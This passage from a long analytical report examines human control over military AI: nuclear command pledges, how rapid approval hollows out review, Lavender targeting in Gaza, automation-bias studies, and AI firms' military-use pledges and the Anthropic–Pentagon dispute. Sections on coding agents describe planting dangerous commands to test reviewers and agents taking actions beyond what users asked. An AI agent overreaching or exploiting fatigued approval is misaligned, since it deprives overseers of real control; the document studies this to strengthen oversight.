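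The American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared a first step towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted against the resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on military AI and its implications for peace and security.

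In the autumn of 2025, the resolution on autonomous weapons won 156 votes in committee, 38 more than the nuclear resolution received in the full Assembly. This complicates the common view that human control of nuclear weapons has wider support than human control of conventional ones. The nuclear commitment does have wider support among the governments that own nuclear weapons, and their support matters more for whether it is kept.

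The states most opposed to nuclear weapons have started asking for the promise themselves. On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. If Depp is right about 2023, the objection then was probably less to human control than to endorsing it in an American text that did not call for disarmament.

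### Why the promise is easier to make for nuclear weapons

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear use places almost no burden on daily operations, because the decision hardly ever arises. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas air defences may have to fire dozens of times in a few minutes.

A mistake with nuclear weapons is also far worse, because an accidental launch could kill millions of people and bring retaliation before anyone could explain the error. Every nuclear power is therefore safer if its rivals keep people in charge, and it can say so without giving up much. With conventional drones, a general may worry more about fighting an enemy whose weapons react faster.

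Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the launch decision under human control. They don't want anyone or anything else to be able to start a nuclear war in their name, and a president who gave the decision to software would lose the most important power of the office. In its white paper of November 2025, China called for human control over weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions".

The wide agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a promise that required them to give something up. The joint paper of 2022 described human control as "consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments gave up nothing by signing it.

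Russia may be a harder case. Depp wrote in 2024 that Russia championed nuclear systems that "blur the line of human control". A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them, and the promise would require it to give that up. In 2026 Russia said that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leadership. That could describe a person making each decision, or leaders switching on an automatic system during a crisis, similar to the imagined patrol boat's area mode.

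### What nobody has defined

The Arms Control Association says there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for how governments may use AI in nuclear operations. As of July 2026, it also knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle.

The most important missing definition is that of "critical". In the example of the heat plumes, software might discard 9,000 signals as wildfires and gas flares and show officers the remaining 30. The officers who assess those 30 are clearly in the loop. But if the software wrongly discards a real missile, or labels a rocket carrying a satellite as an attack, it has already affected what the officers can know. A government could reasonably call the filter a routine tool and the assessment the critical action, and it would then be keeping the 2022 promise.

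The same problem arises with advice. If a planning program examines 40 possible responses and presents three, the president can choose freely among the three but may never learn that a less destructive option was among the other 37. Human advisers also leave options out, but a president can ask them why and may not get a reliable answer to that question from a program.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few. Petrov worked at the informing stage, far from the decision to launch. The statement by Biden and Xi would not require a human in his role. The 2022 paper probably would, but it does not ensure that the officer has any evidence besides the software's output. If one program had combined the satellite and radar data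 into a single high-confidence warning, Petrov would have found it much harder to doubt.

Experts, including former military officials, have also warned about corrupted data in nuclear command systems. A person who approves a launch because of false data still controls the decision in the sense that Biden and Xi used, but that kind of control does little to make their promise reassuring.

SIPRI (2025) observed that AI had advanced quickly while governance in this area remained centred on keeping a human in the loop. The most likely form of drift is therefore outpacing, in which software gradually takes over the work that "informing" once described without any government amending its promise. Preventing this would require more specific commitments, such as a guarantee that officers can always check a warning against a sensor whose data has not passed through the same software.

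### The promise under the Trump administration

The Trump administration has kept the promise in its own statements. In October 2025, its acting representative at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva, repeated the language of Biden's posture review almost word for word and reaffirmed the commitment with Britain and France. The United States voted against the UN resolution within weeks of that statement. The administration seems to object more to other governments' texts on the subject than to the principle.

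The US report of May 2026 changed the wording slightly. The United States now retains a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The earlier wording was "for all actions critical to informing and executing" those decisions. The new text may require less, although it adds the firmer-sounding phrase "in all cases". The old text required a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the warning process and another somewhere in the launch process might satisfy the new one. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may have intended no change.

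If they did intend one, outsiders would have trouble finding out, since governments keep the details of nuclear command secret. Only Congress can repeal the defence act's policy on "positive human actions", which concerns the execution of an order. But the promise to keep people involved in warning and advice appears only in statements that the administration can revise by itself.

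## When approval is too fast to be judgment

A rule that an officer must approve every strike usually leaves open how long the officer must look. An army can keep the rule and its official reading, and still end up with approvals that involve almost no thought. This is outpacing, and simple arithmetic explains much of it:

time per decision = reviewers × hours worked ÷ decisions

Imagine a targeting cell of six officers who each work eight hours a day. Before the army buys software, the officers study 24 possible targets a day. The software then proposes more and more targets.

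| Proposals a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 24 | 2 hours |
| 480 | 6 minutes |
| 2,880 | 1 minute |
| 8,640 | 20 seconds |

With two hours per proposal, an officer can read the raw intelligence and argue with a colleague about it. Six minutes is enough to read the software's summary. At 20 seconds, an officer can do little more than read a name and click, and approves 1,440 proposals in a shift with no breaks.

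When reviewers have little time for each target, it becomes reasonable for them to rely on the software, because it is usually right and they don't have time to find out when it is wrong. Commanders may then take the rarity of refusals as proof that the software is reliable and ask for more targets, which leaves even less time for each one. Throughout this process, everyone follows the rule requiring human approval, and the log contains an approval for every strike.

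If the army decided to spend half an hour on each proposal, an officer could review 16 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing 8,640 a day would take 540 officers. An army that bought the software to save staff is unlikely to add that many officers.

The time that software saves can also go into better decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a system called Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the old work was presumably collecting and sorting information, so the thought given to each decision need not have fallen as much as the staff did. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether commanders used the saved time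 to think or to strike more targets.

### Lavender

The best-known case of fast approval comes from Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the Lavender system compared Gaza's residents with known militants and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100. Four said it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

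About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's picks and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, according to the sources, officers had to treat its output much like an order and did not need to look at the intelligence behind it. For junior suspects, they only checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". The expected harm to civilians was examined afterwards.

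The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone, although the magazine attributes the male-or-female check to its sources more generally. B. also said that he handled dozens of targets a day. Even six dozen, at 20 seconds each, would have taken him only 24 minutes, so the number of targets did not require him to be that quick, at least if he had no other duties. Another officer said that junior militants were not worth the manpower. The equation gives the most time a reviewer could have, but an institution can decide to use much less.

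A longer check of the same kind would hardly have helped. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, who would then pass the check. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

The actual error rate may have been higher than the measured one. B. said superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when there weren't enough, the army attacked people with lower scores. Mistakes should be more common at a lower threshold, so accuracy measured at a higher one does not carry over.

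The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The claim about directives is easier to believe, and it is consistent with outpacing, in which written directives require an independent examination but officers under pressure check only a voice.

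*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the account of seconds per target was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Slower review would solve this problem only if the reviewer checked other sources.

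The Lieber Institute writes that rapid approval and permissive rules on civilian deaths contributed to an estimated 72,000 civilian casualties in the war's first 15 months. That total covers the whole war, so it can't show how many people died because an officer approved a name too quickly.

### How often people defer to a machine

People also accept a machine's wrong answer even when they have time to catch the mistake, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

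That example comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz is the official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's directive. He and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

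People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge therefore seems to make people more deferential than none. But some of these changes were improvements, so the percentages measure willingness to switch more than error.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and separated good switches from bad ones. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Those are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment.

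This is encouraging for armed forces, but it is weak evidence that military training is the reason. In practice rounds, the public group identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, little better than chance, while the cadets identified 77%. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who are good at a task have more reason to trust their own judgment.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice can kill people too, so more refusals are not always better. In 1988 the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

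Doctors have done much worse than the cadets in one experiment and about as well in another. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong out of 40. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share for very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

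The gap may exist partly because the cadets and pathologists gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the radiologists apparently did not have to. An officer who works through a list of proposed targets is in the radiologists' position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. None of these experiments tested people during a long night shift with a superior demanding more targets.

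### Approving what AI agents do

Programmers who use AI agents make this kind of decision all day. An agent writes software and runs commands on the programmer's computer, and it can ask permission before each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

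A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. To find out whether people were checking commands before approving them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and swap one permission request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

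That fall from 17% to 5% is about the closest anyone has come to measuring outpacing directly. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, the low stakes explain the drop within sessions less well than the overall rate, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

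The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to disagree with. People evidently can review an agent's work when the decision is worth their attention.

People who care about quality can still approve actions too quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a vendor should not read them as growing trust.

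Anthropic responded by making the automated check, rather than human approval, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from August 14. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. An arms maker could similarly argue that if human approval catches one error in seven, software should replace it. The argument has some force, but it needs a measured catch rate for the software under realistic conditions, and it is much harder to test software on wartime targets than on commands. Promises of human judgment are also meant to ensure that somebody is accountable for a death, and a better catch rate would not ensure that.

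### The case for judging earlier

According to the Lieber Institute, the United States holds that commanders also exercise judgment when they plan a mission, set its parameters and write the rules of engagement. A person who limits a loitering munition to one type of vehicle, a small area and two hours may have thought harder than one who clicks "approve" 1,440 times. Singapore argued in Geneva that in air defence, people may have time to think only at this earlier stage.

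This is a good reply when someone has actually made the decision in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do this. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

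The advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than separate approval did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person approved 133 at the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against firm limits, since few people set any. It does show that we can't assume people judged earlier just because they had the chance.

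If the officers' account of Lavender is right, people did exercise judgment, but they did so before anyone looked at a particular house. They say commanders chose a score threshold, accepted an error rate of about 10%, and fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill, up to 15 or 20 according to two sources. The military denies making such assessments by category. Whether a strike is proportionate depends on who is in the house, and a fixed number cannot take that into account.

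People also need to renew their earlier judgments when a system's settings change. The hand-checked sample could justify trusting Lavender at the threshold then in use. Once officers lowered the threshold to find more targets, somebody needed to check a new sample.

### How to tell whether review is real

Refusal rates are the easiest evidence to collect, but they mean little without an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch cannot exceed the refusal rate divided by the error rate. If 10% of the software's targets are wrong and officers refuse 2% of all targets, they catch at most a fifth of the mistakes, and fewer if some of the targets they refuse were correct. A refusal rate near zero is reassuring only if independent checks show the error rate is also near zero.

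Review times can show that an approval was too fast to involve judgment, but they cannot prove that a slower one was careful. Records should list the time spent on each decision, because averages can hide rushed approvals. For example, ten one-hour reviews and fifty ten-second reviews average about ten minutes. What the reviewer opened also matters. An officer who spends five minutes on the software's summary is less likely to find an error than one who spends two minutes on the intercepted call it is based on.

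Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, test attention directly. An army could insert false targets during exercises and compare the catch rates in the first and eighth hours. This would be riskier in live operations, because the army would have to ensure that no false target was ever passed to a weapon.

Audits can cover real decisions. A second team would review a random sample of approvals and refusals, using the original intelligence but not the software's recommendation, and record its own answers. If the team disagrees with many of the approvals, the original review was weak. To assess judgment exercised earlier, auditors would check whether planners ever narrowed an area or turned down a mission, and whether limits changed because of mistakes or because commanders wanted more targets.

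The Lieber Institute recommends minimum review protocols, which could turn such findings into a limit on the number of approvals. If audits showed that reviewers needed at least 15 minutes per target, an officer could approve no more than 32 targets in an eight-hour shift, and the software's remaining proposals would have to wait. Commanders would dislike that limit most when they were busiest, so the protocols would need to restrict local waivers.

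Armed forces would probably keep these figures from the public, but they could show them to legislators. The Pentagon's yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons probably leave out software that only recommends targets, so Congress would have to ask separately for that software's refusal rates and audit results.

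## How AI companies changed their pledges on military use

Some of the limits on how AI is used in war come from the companies that sell it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each listed military uses they would refuse. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024, and Google deleted its list in 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon but kept two, and it spent much of 2026 in court over the government's response.

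A company can put a pledge on military use in a statement of principles, which limits its own work, or in a usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its product. The company writes both by itself and can change either overnight without telling anyone. Outsiders have signed nothing, so they usually can't sue when the company deletes a pledge, and they may not notice unless someone saved the old page. A limit in a signed contract is harder to change because both sides must agree. But the customer also has a say in the wording, and a customer with a large budget and several willing suppliers can insist on removing the limit.

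### Google's list of uses it would not pursue

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Google supplied some of the AI. Most of its employees learned of this in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The company replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, but in June it told staff that it would not renew the contract.

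Days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles. They included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it.
- Weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
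- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

This was much less than the employees had asked for. In the same document, Google said that it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that its list of applications it would not pursue might change. Maven itself might have been allowed under the rule on weapons, because the principal purpose of its software was arguably to sort video.

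The list still seems to have affected Google's decisions. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and because it lacked some of the required certifications. In 2022, with the same list in force, Google won a share of the successor contract. It may have been reading the principles more loosely, but the new contract also divided the work among four companies, which made it easier for any of them to decline a particular job.

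Google openly removed the list when it published new principles on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and said that companies and governments with shared values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This keeps the last item on the old list in a softer form, but the specific bans on weapons and surveillance are gone.

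The argument about competition explains why Google might want to arm democracies, but not why it also deleted the line on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted norms. A better argument for a rewrite, missing from the post, is that the "principal purpose" test no longer suited the technology, though that would be a reason to write a better test. Unlike a drone, a general-purpose model that can both draft emails and rank targets doesn't really have a principal purpose, so the old wording might have allowed almost anything.

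Google's military business has since grown. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude in classified systems.

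### How OpenAI dropped "military and warfare"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On January 10 the company replaced the policy with a shorter one that no longer mentioned the military. It did not announce that it had lifted the ban. The Intercept, a news site, noticed the missing words two days later.

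OpenAI said it had wanted clearer principles that were easier to apply. The new policy still told users not to harm others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. An executive explained that month that the old ban had seemed to exclude work the company thought worthwhile, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. This is a fair point, because a ban on "military" use also covers harmless software, such as an appointment system for army dentists. But OpenAI could have listed exceptions for harmless uses. Instead, it removed the whole "military and warfare" category and relied on the wording about weapons to restrict military use.

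In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril on systems that defend against drones. It said this fitted its policies because the aim was to protect people, not harm them. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense, and the Pentagon's directive also treats such systems as weapons. OpenAI therefore seems to have reinterpreted its remaining ban as covering only weapons meant to hurt people, though few people would object in this case. In June 2025, about 17 months after dropping its general ban, the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes that included "warfighting" uses.

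### What OpenAI's clause with the Pentagon forbids

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three red lines. One of them, which has no exceptions, is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

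The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself, but only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires "human control", so the scope of the ban depends on rules outside the contract.

The imagined patrol boat can illustrate how the clause would apply under different policies. In this example, the boat hunts attack craft for six hours in its area mode, and an OpenAI model picks its targets over a satellite link.

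| If Department policy says | The clause forbids |
|---|---|
| An operator must approve each target | The area mode |
| The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably nothing, if officials have approved the boat and someone can switch it off |
| People must be able to monitor the boat and correct it | The area mode only when nobody is watching |
| Nothing about people | Nothing |

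The second row is the policy in force, Directive 3000.09, which sets no minimum for human involvement. American diplomats have denied for years that the law requires "human control", the words on which OpenAI's clause depends. The United States joined the Geneva report of September 2026, which includes the word "control", but on the American view people can exercise that control before launch. The third row resembles the standard in the president's June memorandum, which ordered a rewrite of the directive. The Pentagon can change which row applies to the clause without asking OpenAI.

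OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording does not have this effect, because American courts normally take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time someone acts. For example, in 1871 a railway gave an injured couple, the Mottleys, free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railway stopped honouring theirs, and the Supreme Court ruled for the railway. Parties who want the old law to keep applying write a "freezing clause" that says so, and the published text has none.

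The precedents are less decisive for Department policy than for law. Congress can't sign away its power to legislate, but a department could agree to follow its own 2023 rules for the life of a contract. The Department doesn't appear to have done so in this one. The contract cites the directive by date, which is the best evidence for OpenAI's reading, but only in a sentence on testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Even if the date fixed the whole directive for the life of the contract, the fixed terms would be those in the second row of the table.

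Several lawyers have reached similar conclusions. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who pointed out that the department can change its policies whenever it wants. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee that the contract amounts to "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing".

A simpler fix than a freezing clause would be to write into the contract that an operator must approve each target. OpenAI did roughly this for surveillance. On March 2, three days after announcing the deal, it published new language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including through data that the government buys. The update shows that the Pentagon would accept stricter, more specific wording on surveillance, but it added nothing on weapons.

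OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone with a jammed radio or an interceptor with seconds to react. The argument is less convincing for the patrol boat, which has six hours and a satellite link. The filters may be the better protection, because OpenAI can update them and use them to check whether anyone crosses a red line. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would tolerate a filter that blocked a lawful operation, given how it treated Anthropic.

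### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for their version were looser than the commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

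In the autumn of 2025, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, in a memorandum with a section subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

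Anthropic had a different reason for each refusal. On weapons, it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) gives examples of what the government may already collect, from social media posts to permits for carrying concealed guns. Reliability is the weaker basis for a long-term pledge, because that objection no longer applies once the models are good enough, while the objection to surveillance would apply however good they became.

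Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

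At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day. On March 4, after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

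The Pentagon kept using Claude in the meantime. In mid-March its AI chief said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). McNamee, in Capital Brief, cites Washington Post sources who said Claude was being used inside Maven, which was suggesting and ranking targets. Varella cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military had also used Claude in the January operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

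None of this necessarily broke Anthropic's terms, which barred lethal autonomous warfare. Most definitions of that exclude software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer approves them quickly. According to Scientific American, Claude summarises information for the department but cannot fire weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation that one of its executives had reportedly questioned. The pledge that caused the dispute therefore did not rule out much of what worries people about AI targeting.

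Replacing Claude was slow, partly because each new model needs security approvals. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

### Two rulings on the designation

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts disagreed, largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

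| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

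In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors. The evidence of danger was weak. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the department tests each new version before use. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

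The appeals court in Washington accepted that argument. It agreed that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but those intentions made no difference under the 2018 law.

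By this reasoning every AI supplier is a potential risk, since they all train their own models. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, which it can change while the Pentagon is using the system. It may therefore have more technical power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had, even though its contract forbids less. The difference between the two companies is that OpenAI accepted the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label.

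Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As December began, the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's order protected Anthropic's other business.

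### Who should set the limits

The government argues that the armed forces answer to elected leaders, not to their suppliers. After an earlier ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that missions depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

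The practical version of this argument is harder to answer. An official told Axios that the two forbidden categories had considerable grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a vendor (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The grey areas are real. Pentagon lawyers might disagree among themselves about whether a drone swarm hunting for scattered tanks is autonomous, and under Anthropic's terms the company's opinion would count as well. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If so, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operations.

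In a January email, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's limits came from understanding how its models fail and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The military could therefore still buy a competitor's product after Anthropic refused.

The appeal to democracy is also weaker than it sounds, because "any lawful use" came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum. Congress has not voted on how much human judgment an autonomous weapon needs, though senators have drafted a rule. Where the law sets no rule, a contract for all lawful uses leaves the decision to the department. Still, Anthropic's executives are not elected either, and if every leading lab refused the same use, a few companies would in effect be setting a rule of war. Varella cites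 five academics who argue that companies cannot be the final decision-makers, and she sees the dispute as a reason for binding international law.

On balance, a supplier has a strong claim to refuse a use for which it thinks its product is unreliable, if it says so before the sale and the army can buy elsewhere. It has a much weaker claim to rule on individual cases during a war. The government's claim to choose a supplier with fewer conditions is as strong as the supplier's claim to refuse, but the government could have done that by letting the contract end. The argument about elected leaders did not require it to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic.

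### What staff, contracts and courts did

Staff protest had its greatest effect at Google in 2018. It ended the company's part in Maven and led to a list of AI uses Google would not pursue, which lasted more than six years. Maven continued under Palantir, which developed it further, and by 2026 it was running on Anthropic's model. Google's employees had leverage in 2018 because the contract was small (executives had told them it was worth about $9 million) and skilled researchers could easily find work elsewhere. In 2025 they could not stop the company from dropping the list. The following year, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but they did so only "in Their Personal Capacities", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the brief committed neither employer to anything.

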